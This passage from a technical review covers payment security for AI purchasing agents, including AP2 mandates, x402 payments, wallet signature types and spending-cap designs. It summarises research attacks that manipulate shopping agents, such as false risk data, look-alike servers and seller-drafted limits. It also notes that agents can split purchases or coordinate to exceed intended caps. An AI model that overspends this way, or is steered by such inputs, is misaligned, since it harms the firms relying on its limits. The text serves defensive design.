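| Shared tools | A competitor's look-alike tool collects transaction numbers and uses them to call the credential provider's tools | Tie each tool name to one server; require callers to sign with their role |
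| Shared credential provider | The provider releases a token belonging to another store's customer | Record the store with each token and check who is asking |
| Look-alike address | One changed character leads the agent to a server that supports only version 0.1, which lacks the newer defences against reuse | Require an exact match and refuse the older version |
| False risk data | A fraudster's own agent reports a low risk and an identity check that never happened | Accept risk data only with a signature from an authorised source |

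The last attack exploits a gap between AP2's documents and its sample code. According to the documents, the trusted surface collects risk data, but Aviv and colleagues found that in the sample code the shopping agent fills in the risk data field and no verifier checks where the data came from.

Aviv and colleagues built their own test system because no complete public deployment of AP2 existed. Their results show that the attacks can work, but do not establish that future services will be vulnerable. The researchers did not test whether card networks or issuers would stop the resulting payments.

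Their scanner for these weaknesses detected between half and all of the test threats, depending on the architecture. With several cooperating agents, the setup used in the camera attack, it missed the false information that misled the buyer's agent. A clean scan would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can't be manipulated.

The limits in an AP2 open mandate cap the damage a manipulated agent can do, provided those limits are right. Under the boxes mandate, such an agent can't pay another supplier or spend more than $450 on one order. In the camera attack, however, the agent drafted the limits from the merchant's information, so the protocol enforced the wrong ones. The purchasing agent's firm would do better to fill in the payee and maximum from its own supplier list and spending rules, and let the agent propose only the items.

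### Authority to spend and authority to judge

Tighter limits reduce the possible damage but leave the agent less to decide. If the mandate names one product, one supplier and an exact quantity, the employee has already made most of the decision. A mandate that allows any packaging up to $450 requires the agent to judge what the firm needs, and a valid signature is not evidence that it judged well.

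Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, objects that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines an agent with $5,000 for a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised the spending and every seller delivered what the agent ordered, but the trip is not the one the user wanted.

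Wagman proposes mandates that also record priorities, acceptable trade-offs and conditions for asking the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 could accommodate that condition if sellers stated refundability in a standard form, because ordinary code could then check it. Code couldn't check "a pleasant hotel" or "good-value packaging" because those instructions need interpretation, and having another LLM interpret them would bring back the risk of manipulation.

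Better mandates would still not determine who pays for a bad decision. According to Wagman, no settled rule divides the loss among the user, the agent's provider, the merchant, the shopping platform and the payment company. Wagman suggests placing it on whichever party could have prevented the harm most cheaply. AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but doesn't allocate liability, and the evidence may favour the wrong side. In the camera example, the merchant could produce a valid mandate for $80, while the buyer would have to prove that the reason for the higher limit was false.

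## Permissions in blockchain wallets

When the purchasing agent pays by card under AP2, a credential provider compares the payment with the employee's mandate before releasing any money. A stablecoin payment often has no intermediary to make this check. The token's contract, a program stored on the blockchain, moves the money and checks only what the wallet signed. The blockchain can enforce the firm's limits only if they are in the signed message or the wallet's program.

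### An x402 payment step by step

In May 2025, Coinbase released x402, which is named after 402, a little-used web status code meaning "Payment Required". Suppose the purchasing agent wants current cardboard prices from a data service that charges $0.01 per request. The service uses a facilitator, a company that checks payments, submits them to the blockchain and usually pays the network fee.

1. The agent requests the prices as it would any web page.
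2. The service replies with code 402 and its terms: the blockchain network, token, amount, receiving address and time allowed.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for those terms, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The service sends the authorisation and its terms to the facilitator, which checks the signature, amount, recipient, expiry and the wallet's balance.
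5. The service prepares the data, and the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain.
6. The service delivers the data once the facilitator reports that the transfer has gone through.

The agent doesn't need an account with the service. The facilitator can't take more than the agent signed for, but it doesn't protect the firm from a bad price. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the facilitator compares the payment with terms that the seller wrote. If a dishonest service asks for $400 and the agent signs, the payment will pass the facilitator's checks.

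*Signed but Unbound* (2026), by You, Joshi and colleagues, found a median x402 payment of about half a cent in a sample of 26,653 USDC authorisations used on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), by Ling, Chen and colleagues, puts the total at about 130 million transactions by May 2026. This total doesn't show how many customers there are, because one operator may control many paying wallets and receiving addresses, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) explains.

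### What a wallet can sign

Wallets can authorise a payment in several ways, most of them named after numbered Ethereum standards (ERC or EIP). These methods differ in who chooses the recipient and when the authority ends.

A direct transfer pays a fixed amount to a fixed address, and the wallet normally sends it at once. If the agent signs a transfer but does not submit it, anyone who obtains a copy can submit it months later, because an ordinary transfer has no expiry date. The transfer becomes invalid only when the wallet uses its sequence number for another transaction.

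A standing allowance gives another party, the spender, the right to take up to a set amount from the wallet. The spender chooses where the money goes and can take it in instalments. The allowance lasts until the spender has used it up or the owner revokes it.

A permit creates the same allowance through a signed message, which someone else can submit to the blockchain. The permit's deadline applies only to submitting the message, so once the allowance exists, the spender can still use it after the deadline.

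An ERC-3009 authorisation is a signed order for one transfer. USDC supports it, and it is the usual way to pay through x402. For the firm's $320 packaging order, it would contain these fields (with the times written out for readability):

```
from:         the firm's wallet
to:           Supplier A's address
value:        320000000
validAfter:   7 December 2026, 09:00
validBefore:  7 December 2026, 09:05
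nonce:        a number the wallet has not used before
```

The value is in millionths of a dollar. The token's contract makes exactly this transfer, only between the two times, then marks the nonce as used so that nobody can repeat the transfer.

Permit2, a shared contract from the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap, offers single-use transfers and allowances that expire. Its basic form lets the spender choose the recipient. x402 uses an extended form in which a separate settlement contract reads the recipient from the signed message and pays only that address.

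An ERC-7710 delegation lets another party act for the wallet under caveats, which narrow that party's authority as they do in a macaroon. A small contract enforces each caveat and can block the transaction. A delegation for one purchase needs caveats that limit the amount, recipient, time and type of action. Without the limit on action type, a delegation that names Supplier A as the recipient could allow both transfers and allowances, and Supplier A could give itself an allowance and then send the money anywhere.

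### Smart accounts, session keys and EIP-7702

An ordinary Ethereum account is controlled by one private key and can't contain spending rules. A smart account is a program on the blockchain, so its owner can add such rules. *SoK: Blockchain Agent-to-Agent Payments* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, ERC-4337. A shared contract receives each request and runs the account's own checks before carrying it out. Those checks can cover the signature, the payee and how much the account has already spent.

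Smart accounts can also accept session keys, which are temporary keys with limited powers. The firm could keep the main key in a hardware security module and give the agent a session key that expires tonight and allows payments only to the ten suppliers' addresses. Someone who copied the session key could pay those suppliers until it expired, but couldn't send the $50,000 elsewhere. Gong recommends session keys for hard limits like these, but would leave software and people outside the blockchain to judge whether an allowed payee is also an appropriate one.

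EIP-7702 gives an ordinary account similar abilities without changing its address. The owner signs an authorisation that names a contract, and the account then runs that contract's code. The original private key still has full control, however, and a thief who has it can bypass every rule in the new code, so the firm must keep it away from the agent.

The other danger is malicious code, which can take every token in the account. According to *Revealing the Dark Side of Smart Accounts*, over 63% of EIP-7702 authorisation transactions were associated with attacks on ordinary accounts, and attackers controlled nearly half of the most frequently authorised contracts. These figures aren't specific to AI agents, but they are a good reason for an agent's wallet to accept only code on a short approved list.

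### A $25 permit for coffee

You et al. show how a wallet can display the right details and still grant too much authority. For example, a person asks an agent to buy a coffee subscription from a shop called Bean & Byte for at most $25 in USDC on Base, by Friday. The agent asks the wallet to sign a permit that names the shop's address as the spender, $25 as the amount and Friday as the deadline.

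Everything on the screen matches the request. A simulation of the permit shows no change in the balance, because a permit only creates an allowance. Once someone submits the permit, whoever controls the shop's key can send the $25 to any address at any later time. Even if the shop is honest, a thief could later steal its key and take the money.

These leftover allowances can add up to more than the firm's $2,000 daily limit. Suppose the purchasing agent signs a $500 permit for each of its ten suppliers over three days, someone submits them all, and then every order falls through. The allowances still total $5,000, and thieves with the suppliers' keys could take all of it in one day. A cap that counts payments when the agent signs them would not stop the thieves.

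### Authority closure

You and colleagues therefore look at everything a signature makes possible. They define the authority closure of a signed object as the set of all transfer sequences out of the payer's account that someone holding the object could cause. The holder may be the agent, the seller, the facilitator or a thief, and may wait, try again or split the amount. The object respects the mandate if

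Auth(σ) ⊆ ⟦M⟧

Here σ is the signed object, Auth(σ) is its authority closure, and ⟦M⟧ is the set of transfer sequences that the mandate M allows. The test fails if even one possible sequence falls outside the mandate.

A wallet can't list every sequence, but it can work out their limits from the signed fields and the code of the contracts that will use them. The network and token must match the mandate, and three further conditions must hold:

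- every possible recipient is a payee in the mandate
- the most that all transfers together can move is no more than the mandate's cap
- every time at which a transfer could happen is within the mandate's time window

For the coffee purchase, the results are as follows.

| Signed object | Possible recipients | Largest total | Possible times | Within the mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer, sent at once | Shop | $25 | Now | Yes, if the network processes it promptly |
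| Direct transfer, kept by the agent | Shop | $25 | No end date | No |
| Allowance or permit | Anyone | $25 | No end date | No |
| ERC-3009 authorisation valid until Friday | Shop | $25 | Until Friday | Yes |
| Delegation with only an amount caveat | Anyone | $25 | No end date | No |
| Delegation limited to transfers, with amount, recipient and time caveats | Shop | $25 | Until Friday | Yes |

A permit fails whatever its amount or deadline, because the spender always chooses the recipient. You et al. also tried a looser definition that trusts an approved payee to decide where its money goes, but ordinary allowances and permits still fail because they don't expire. A wallet that has to enforce a payee and a deadline should refuse both and ask for an ERC-3009 authorisation or a properly limited delegation.

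### Tests on 2,130 signed objects

You et al. built a checker called Closure that applies these conditions before the wallet signs. To test it, they generated 2,130 objects in 13 families, such as permits, ERC-3009 authorisations and delegations. Some were correct, while others had faults such as a look-alike address, a misplaced decimal point or a late deadline. They then ran 62,979 short programs that tried to move money with these objects on a local copy of the contracts. At least one program moved money outside the mandate for 1,680 of the objects, and none did for the other 450.

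| Check | Violating objects accepted, out of 1,680 |
|---|---|
| Payee, amount, token and network match | 570 |
| The same, plus expiry | 295 |
| Address allow-list with amount, token and network checks | 646 |
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 |
| Simulation plus a search for leftover allowances | 630 |
| Closure | 0 |

Combining the field-and-expiry check with the allow-list helped only partly, since 265 violating objects passed both. Ninety of these were permits or Permit2 objects with the same problem as the coffee permit. Another 90 became valid before the mandate began, and 55 broke a limit by a tiny amount or by one second.

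The last 30 were pairs of authorisations for a single payment, which can occur when an agent retries after a timeout. If the purchasing agent signs two $320 authorisations for one packaging order, each looks correct on its own, but together they allow $640. Closure caught these pairs because it received both signatures together. A wallet that receives them minutes apart would have to keep a record of the first to catch the duplicate.

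Closure rejected all 1,680 violating objects and accepted all 450 others, typically taking no more than 12 microseconds per decision. The same team wrote the checker, the faults and the test programs, which makes the perfect score less surprising. As a partly independent test, the team let an automated tool compose its own attacks on a sample of 71 objects. Its attacks succeeded against 49 of the 56 violating objects and none of the other 15. The team generated all the objects, so the results don't show how often real agents receive such requests.

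Closure's guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- The contracts on its approved list behave as their source code specifies. A mistake in a trusted contract could let money out even though Closure had accepted the signature.
- The wallet holds the right mandate, with the shop's name already translated into the right address.
- Nobody has stolen the payer's key.
- The account has no other open authorisations, apart from approvals of Permit2 and approved delegation code.
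- A direct transfer happens as soon as the wallet signs it.

The last assumption often fails because a transfer can wait in a queue. You et al. therefore advise wallets to refuse ordinary transfers when a mandate has a deadline. Closure also rejects anything involving an unknown contract, which is safe but will block some legitimate payments until someone updates the list.

The team also added Closure to x402's standard client software in two local test shops. The approved $25 purchases went through. In one shop, Closure refused a $26 request before signing, although the client's own limit was $40. Checking before signing fits x402 well because the wallet still has the mandate then, while the facilitator never receives it.

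### Flaws in x402 services

An ERC-3009 authorisation limits the payer's loss to one amount, paid to one address. Sellers and facilitators have less protection, and most of the x402 flaws that researchers found in 2026 cost them money.

| Flaw | Who usually loses | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
| Seller delivers before the transfer settles | Seller | Deliver after settlement, or undo the work if settlement fails |
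| One authorisation unlocks several deliveries | Seller | Record its identifier in a single step before delivery and refuse repeats |
| Authorisation covers the price but not the product | Seller | Include a hash of the request in what the wallet signs |
| Seller charges for usage after delivering | Seller | Hold the maximum in escrow, or collect in small instalments |
| Anyone who has the authorisation can submit it | Payer | Let only the recipient submit it |
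| Facilitator carries out a stranger's instructions | Facilitator | Allow a fixed set of operations and cap fees |
| Web caches store paid content | Seller | Instruct caches not to store it |
| Payment requests contain personal data | People named in them | Remove the data before sending |

*When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 facilitators that handled 99% of x402 transactions. Each broke at least one of eight security rules, and the researchers found 31 vulnerabilities. For ethical reasons, they did not fully exploit most of them, so many are strong signs of risk rather than demonstrated losses. By 6 February 2026, Coinbase and two other companies had confirmed six of the vulnerabilities and fixed some.

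Sellers deliver before payment settles partly because their software does so by default. Wang and colleagues found that Coinbase's package for Flask, a common web framework, released paid content after the facilitator's first check, even if settlement later failed. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) measured up to a 5.18% chance that sellers who did not wait for settlement would deliver without being paid, even with an honest facilitator. On one live service, a single payment produced 248 deliveries.

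Waiting for settlement is harder when the seller doesn't know the price in advance, as with AI services that charge by the length of the answer. For these cases, x402 has an "upto" scheme, in which the payer signs a maximum amount. Ling and colleagues tested an AI service from the company Thirdweb that checked the allowance without reserving any money. In one test, the service was never paid for almost 98% of the output it delivered. Escrow would prevent this, but it adds a blockchain transaction and a delay.

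Ling and colleagues also found that none of Coinbase's four official software packages properly checked which product a payment was for. In all 100 trials, an authorisation for one item unlocked another at the same price. *Signed but Unbound* describes a fix that needs no change to the token. The wallet chooses the nonce, so it can replace the random number with a hash of the order, which the seller can recompute. With this change, all 300 attempts to claim a payment for a different order failed.

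The flaw that most directly affects the purchasing agent's firm is that anyone holding a copy of an authorisation can often submit it. This was true of 98.7% of authorisations in the Base sample. A stranger can't redirect the money but can submit the payment before the facilitator does. The facilitator's attempt then fails, and the seller may refuse to deliver although the firm has paid, in which case the firm loses the price of that one order.

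ERC-3009 has a version of its transfer authorization that only the recipient can submit. For a facilitator to submit it on behalf of a seller with an ordinary account, the recipient has to be a contract that forwards the money to the seller. MandateLock, a forwarding contract built by You et al., rejected all 10,800 altered mandates in their tests. A settlement cost $0.00090, compared with $0.00072 for a normal x402 transfer. However, the wallet shows the contract's address as the payee, which they confirmed in MetaMask. An allow-list that compares only addresses would then have to include the forwarding contract, which can pay any seller. The wallet therefore has to check the real seller in the mandate and compute the nonce from the mandate.

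Facilitators can also lose their own funds. Wang and colleagues found that one of the busiest facilitators would send a customer's instructions to any contract the customer chose, which could have given away the facilitator's tokens. The company acknowledged the problem and began restricting what its software would run.

Some risks arise before or outside the payment. Li and colleagues showed that a seller could get agents to choose it 71.8% of the time by manipulating its description in a directory of paid services. The purchasing agent's list of ten suppliers would stop it from paying such a seller.

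Payment requests can also reveal personal data, because the web address and description go to both the seller and the facilitator. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) presents a filter that removes names, email addresses and similar details before the agent sends the request. On 2,000 artificial examples, 97% of what the filter flagged was personal data, but its overall score implies it missed about one item in six.

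## Spending limits

A wallet can sign a hundred authorisations, each with the right supplier, amount and deadline. At $500 each, these valid payments would empty the firm's $50,000 account. To prevent that, the enforcement point has to add up the payments, and how well this works depends largely on how it counts them.

### Types of cap

A cap limits the amount or number of payments. The purchasing agent already has two, $500 per payment and $2,000 per day, and the firm could add others.

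| Cap | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Per payment | $500 | The agent makes 100 payments of $500 |
| Per period | $2,000 a day | The agent spends the same again the next day |
| Per payee | $600 a week for each supplier | Ten suppliers together receive $6,000 a week |
| Per task | $450 for one order of boxes | Several tasks run at once, each with its own cap |
| By count | Six payments a day | Each of the six can be of any size |
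| Prefunding | $2,000 in the agent's own wallet | A program refills the wallet automatically |

The firm needs several of these caps together. With only a daily cap, the agent could spend the whole $2,000 on one wrong order. A per-payee cap limits what a single dishonest supplier can take, which the other caps do only indirectly.

A count cap is mostly useful against many small payments. If a fault makes the agent order a $5 roll of tape every minute, the daily cap stops it only after 400 orders, whereas a cap of six payments a day stops it at $30. The same cap would not work for buying data through x402, where an agent may have good reason to make hundreds of one-cent payments a day.

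Prefunding requires no counting at all. The firm moves $2,000 into a separate wallet, and the balance is the cap. A thief who copies that wallet's key can bypass every rule in the wallet service's software and still take no more than $2,000. This protection disappears if a program tops up the wallet whenever the balance runs low, because the real cap is then whatever the program will transfer. Without automatic top-ups, the agent stops when the money runs out, perhaps on a Saturday when the firm urgently needs a spare part. (An agent that trades in markets also needs a limit on losses, since prices can fall after a purchase that met every cap.)

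### Three ways to count a day

A limit of $2,000 a day can mean at least three different things. The simplest method is to total spending for each calendar day and reset the total at midnight. An attacker can then spend $2,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $2,000 two minutes later. If the wallet service resets at midnight UTC, the limit for a firm in New York resets at 7 p.m. in winter, soon after the staff have gone home.

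A rolling window closes that gap. Before each payment, the wallet service adds up everything the agent has spent in the past 24 hours and refuses the payment if it would bring the total above $2,000. The service has to store the time and amount of every recent payment instead of a single total.

The token bucket, a method from network engineering that has nothing to do with card tokens, limits speed as well as volume. The bucket holds at most an amount B and refills at a steady rate r. For each request, the service first updates the level:

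level = min(B, level + r × time since the last update)

A token bucket limits spending with a balance that refills at a steady rate r, up to a maximum B. The limiter approves a payment if the balance covers it, then subtracts the amount. Suppose B is $500 and r is $2,000 a day, or about $83 an hour. The agent starts with a full bucket at 9 a.m. and pays $450, which leaves $50. A $320 order then has to wait until about 12:15 p.m. B also serves as a per-payment cap, since the balance can never cover a payment above $500.

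Over any time t, the agent can spend at most

B + r × t

because it starts with no more than B and receives no more than r × t. For one day that is $500 + $2,000 = $2,500.

| Method | Most in one hour | Most in any 24 hours | Most in any 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar day, $2,000 | $4,000, around midnight | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| Rolling 24 hours, $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $14,000 |
| Token bucket, $500 and $2,000 a day | $583 | $2,500 | $14,500 |

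The methods differ little over a week but a great deal in the first hour, when a thief with a stolen key is likely to act. The bucket is clearly best at limiting losses in that hour. It is a poor fit for a firm that places four $450 orders every Monday morning, because the last order would wait until early Tuesday morning. A firm that wants both the bucket's low first-hour limit and a strict limit of $2,000 in any 24 hours can set the refill rate at $1,500 a day.

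### Splitting a purchase

An agent can get around a per-payment cap by splitting a purchase, even when it isn't under attack. If the wallet service refuses a $1,350 machine part, the agent may find that the supplier accepts three instalments of $450. Each payment is below the $500 cap, and the total is below $2,000.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of rules that judge one transaction at a time. An agent can repeat, split or carefully time payments to exceed the limit the owner intended, even though each payment is valid. Cooperating agents can also divide the payments so that each agent stays within its own limits. A weekly cap for each payee catches the instalments if it covers all the firm's agents.

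### Parallel requests

Even a correct total fails if two requests read it at the same moment. Suppose a larger company has $5,000 left in its monthly budget, and its agent sends two orders of $4,000 simultaneously:

1. The service handling the order for a printer reads the remaining budget, $5,000.
2. Before it records anything, the service handling the order for a scanner reads the same $5,000.
3. Both find that $4,000 is less than $5,000 and approve.
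4. The company pays $8,000, which is $3,000 more than it had left.

The remedy is to reserve the money before paying, and to check and reserve in one indivisible step. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states the condition that must hold at all times, where B is now the whole budget:

reserved + committed ≤ B

Committed money has been spent, and reserved money belongs to payments still in progress. In a database, one statement can do the check and the reservation:

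```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved = reserved + 4000
WHERE reserved + committed + 4000 <= cap
```

The database makes the scanner's request wait until the printer's is finished. The printer order reserves $4,000, so the scanner's request then fails the condition and the service refuses it. When the printer payment succeeds, the service moves the $4,000 from reserved to committed. If the payment definitely fails, the service cancels the reservation.

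Any claim that a product enforces a budget should therefore explain how the product handles simultaneous requests. Zhou and Zhang note that the guarantee of Bounded Agents, a research system that tracks agents' budgets, assumes that the system admits requests one at a time. *APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for web services, guarantees that spending stays within the budget if the service checks every payment before settling it and no payment has a negative amount. The second condition matters because subtracting a payment of −$1,000 would add $1,000 to the remaining budget. The ledger in *TrustBound* rejects any new entry with a negative amount.

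Some payments, such as those for the car's charging sessions, have no fixed price at approval. The service has to reserve a maximum, perhaps $60, and if the session costs $23, it releases the other $37 when charging ends. Until then, the driver can't spend that $37.

### Crashes, timeouts and retries

Software that enforces a spending limit is safer if it records each payment before requesting it, because it could crash between the two steps. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a payment ledger in which a program outside the agent records an identifier, payee and limit, then asks a payment provider to issue a virtual card or similar instruction. If the program crashes between these steps, the ledger counts a payment that never happened, which uses up some of the budget but loses no money. If the program requested the card first, a crash could leave a usable card that the ledger doesn't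 include.

A retry should reuse the same identifier as its idempotency key so that both the ledger and the provider count the order only once. In a small test of APEX, all ten repeated requests with the same key returned the original payment token instead of a new one. The test shows that the feature exists, but it is too small to show how the feature behaves under heavy load.

After a timeout, *Provable Authority* requires the service to ask the payment provider for the outcome before submitting anything new. The service also has to keep the money reserved in the meantime, and this is easy to get wrong. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, divided between two programs called A and B:

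1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment, but the reply is lost.
3. The controlling program assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the budget.
4. B receives that share and makes another payment.
5. A's delayed payment goes through.

Three payments have now drawn on a budget meant for two. Idempotency keys would not have helped, because the payments were for separate orders. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, an uncertain payment stays charged to the budget, however much time passes, until the service has an authenticated receipt, reliable proof that nothing happened, or a decision to write the amount off for good. They checked the rule with automated searches through possible sequences of events and with two database programs that they deliberately crashed. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, but they have not tested the rule on a live payment system.

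The rule reduces how much the agent can spend while a payment's outcome is unknown. A single $400 payment, for example, reserves a fifth of its $2,000 daily cap. An attacker could also fill the cap with reservations to block legitimate orders.

### Budgets for several agents

The same problem arises when an agent hands work to other agents, such as when the purchasing agent starts two sub-agents, one for packaging and one for spare parts, under the shared $2,000 cap. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that no set of independent checks can protect a shared budget. In its example, two agents share a budget of 10 but can't see each other's spending. Each sees that nothing has been spent and spends 6, so the total reaches 12 even though neither agent made a mistake.

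That leaves two workable arrangements. Both sub-agents can reserve money from one ledger, or the firm can give each a fixed share, such as $1,200 for packaging and $800 for parts. A single ledger lets either agent use whatever money remains, but it has to be reachable for every payment. Fixed shares work without contact between the agents, but the parts agent can't use what the packaging agent has left over. According to Zhu and Wang, this trade-off is unavoidable because agents that have lost contact with each other can keep spending safely only from shares that nobody else can use.

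Narrowed credentials don't cap the combined spending of several agents. If a purchasing agent copies a macaroon with a $320 limit to two sub-agents, each copy is valid and together they allow $640. Zhu and Wang point out that AIP, a delegation protocol, has the same limitation. Its dollar ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software has to track the total.

*Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of AI agents exceeding their budgets, tries to prevent programs from copying a budget by using the programming language. It represents a budget as an object that a program can move or split but not duplicate. A parent agent can split off one cent for a sub-task and then no longer has that cent. Code that spends the same budget twice does not compile. The method limits what agents spend on calls to AI models, not payments to merchants. It also protects a budget only inside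 one program, so two programs on different computers still need a ledger or fixed shares.

Closing a task should not release money that an agent may already have spent. In TrustBound's example, a trip has a $500 allowance, and an agent has claimed $300 of it when the user cancels. The $300 stays reserved. An allowance that no agent has claimed goes back to the user's budget.

Per-task caps also need an overall limit. Ten tasks capped at $450 each could spend $4,500 in total, more than twice the firm's daily limit. *Access Control for Agentic AI* proposes allocating each task's allowance from one rolling budget for the principal, so that the combined spending of simultaneous tasks cannot exceed that budget.

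### Limiting the number of corrections

For some risks, limiting the number of payments works better than limiting the amount. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies batches of payments in which a recipient may change at the last minute. In its example, an unsupervised finance agent has to make one payment of 12 units and three of 4 units. The payer has named a recipient and one alternative for each payment in advance, but at most one payment in the batch may go to its alternative.

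The business later changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment service can verify the change, so the service has to accept any approved recipient. An attacker who controls the agent can therefore mix old and new recipients.

Zheng and colleagues measure the damage as wrong-payment principal, the total of all completed payments that are not part of the plan the business chose:

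wrong-payment principal = Σ w(e), for every completed payment e outside the true plan

Here w(e) is the amount of payment e before refunds or fees. The two caps being compared limit payments to alternative recipients, and each is as tight as possible without blocking an approved plan.

| Cap on payments to alternative recipients | Worst wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units | 12 to the old recipient; 4 each to three alternatives | 24 |
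| One payment | 12 to the old recipient; 4 to one alternative | 16 |

The amount cap has to be at least 12 units, or the business could not change the recipient of the largest payment. A cap of 12 also allows three unwanted changes of 4 units each. No rule could bring the worst case below 16 units without blocking an approved plan, because another approved plan keeps the old recipient for the 12-unit payment and changes the recipient of one 4-unit payment. The service cannot determine which plan is the true one.

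The example flatters the count cap. When a quarter of the payments in a batch may change, the count cap can reduce the worst case by at most one third, and amounts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 reach exactly that maximum. With more varied amounts, the measured reductions were smaller:

| Test | Changes allowed | Reduction in worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated bank transactions, batches of 16–64 | A quarter of payments | 16.23–16.88% |
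| Artificial payment scenarios, batches of 16–64 | A quarter of payments | 10.12–12.52% |
| Simulated bank transactions, batches of 32 | One payment | 2.62% |
| Simulated bank transactions, batches of 64 | One payment | 1.32% |
| 760 payment scenarios in their original form | One payment | 2.69% |

The team also ran one batch of eight payments through MetaMask's delegation software on a local test system. The count cap reduced the worst loss by 13.74%, and all 37 approved plans still went through. The team invented the recipients and possible changes in the batch tests, and extended those tests after earlier ones showed small gains. The percentages therefore illustrate the mathematics and aren't estimates of what a real company would save.

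The advantage disappears if all payments are equal or if half or more of them may change. It also depends on one shared count, because an attacker could start again if reissuing a credential reset it. Most importantly, if the service can verify the true plan before the payments are due, it can block every wrong payment, whichever cap is chosen. A firm that learns of a supplier's new bank account should therefore delay payment until someone has confirmed the account, and rely on a count cap only for payments that can't wait. The firm needs no special software for the cap, since a correctly set manual limit on the number of changes gives the same protection.

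### Contactless cards

Banks have long capped both the amount and the number of contactless card payments. Anyone who finds a lost card can tap it without knowing the PIN, so the caps have to limit the loss until the bank blocks the card.

EU Delegated Regulation 2018/389 normally requires strong customer authentication, such as a card plus a PIN, but Article 11 exempts contactless payments of up to €50. The bank must ask for authentication again after either a running total of €150 or five consecutive payments, and it can choose which limit to apply. Five payments of €50 come to €250, so a bank that only counts payments risks a larger loss than one that adds up the amounts. But counting payments means that a customer who buys five coffees has to enter a PIN sooner.

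Article 12 exempts unattended terminals for transport fares and parking fees, with no limit on the amount. A driver at a car park barrier can't easily stop to enter a PIN, and many such machines have no keypad. The article doesn't mention terminals for charging electric cars.

The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU but raised the figures to £100 per payment and £300 in total. In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority decided to replace the fixed figures and let card issuers with good fraud controls set their own limits from March 2026. Each bank then has to weigh fraud against convenience when it sets its caps, much as a firm does for its agent.

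A payment card's chip can enforce spending caps even when the terminal has no connection to the bank. Under EMV, the international standard for chip cards, the chip can count the offline payments since its last contact with the bank, and often adds up their amounts. Below a lower limit, it approves the payment offline. Between the lower limit and an upper one, it requests the bank's approval through the terminal but may still approve the payment if the terminal can't connect. Above the upper limit, it declines any payment the bank has not approved. A successful online payment lets the bank reset the counters.

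An offline chip works like a sub-agent with a fixed share of the budget. It needs no information about the account's other cards, but the bank has to add up the limits of all the cards to know how much it could lose. A carmaker could put a similar counter in the chip that holds a car's contract key to limit charging at stations that have lost their connection.

### How to choose a cap

A sensible cap is based on what the agent normally buys. Suppose the firm's largest ordinary order in the past six months was $430 and its highest daily total was $1,700. Caps of $500 per order and $2,000 per day would leave a little room without allowing much more than the firm needs.

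The daily cap has to fit the busiest day, so it is usually too loose for a whole week. If the agent typically spends $3,000 a week, a weekly cap of $4,000 would rarely interfere. Without the weekly cap, an attacker who spent up to the daily cap for seven days could take $14,000. The weekly cap would limit that loss to $4,000. The firm should also ask whether it could bear losing the full amount the caps allow for as long as an attack might go unnoticed.

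Different kinds of purchase need different caps. A $500 limit suits packaging, but under the same limit a data service that normally charges $0.01 per request could charge 50,000 times that. The firm could give the agent a separate wallet for such services with $10 in it, enough for 1,000 requests at the usual price. Papper argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that an owner has less reason to worry about an agent with $10 than one with $1,000, and can therefore let the agent with $10 try more services without supervision.

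### Cloudflare Wallets and sequences of payments

Papper's article describes a planned wallet for AI agents, announced in August 2026 by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. The owner keeps stablecoins in an Account Wallet and creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent. Each Virtual Wallet can have an allowance, an allow-list and a maximum transaction size. A company could, for example, give every employee $100 a week for AI services. Anyone who reaches the limit can ask an authorised person to raise it or to add money once. Adding money once is safer because the limit returns to normal afterwards.

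At the announcement, users could only reserve a name. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reported on 30 September that the company's related service for sellers, the Monetization Gateway, was in a closed beta for selected US buyers and sellers. There is still little practical evidence of how well the wallet's caps work.

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* criticises the design itself. Each of the three controls compares the current payment with a fixed limit, and none can express a relationship between payments. InfoQ lists rules that companies often want and can't write with these controls:

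- The agent may pay a vendor only after checking it against an approved catalogue.
- It may not pay two vendors for the same thing within an hour.
- It needs approval before its first purchase from a new merchant.

InfoQ finds the same gap at other wallet providers, which leave it to each customer's own software to combine the limits into rules.

An allowance relates payments by adding them up, but the total doesn't show whether two payments were for the same thing. If a purchasing agent orders boxes for $420 from one approved supplier, loses track of the order, and buys the same boxes from another for the same price, it has spent $840. Both payments meet the per-payment cap, the daily cap and the allow-list. The caps limit the loss, but detecting the duplicate requires a record of what each payment was for.

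InfoQ also asks what happens when an agent sends several payments at once. If Cloudflare's software checks each payment before the others have reduced the allowance, all of them could pass and together exceed it. Cloudflare has not published how its software handles this case. Once the wallets accept money, a firm can test this by putting $10 in a Virtual Wallet, setting the allowance to $1, sending twenty 10-cent payments at the same moment and checking whether more than ten go through.

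## Policy engines and human approval

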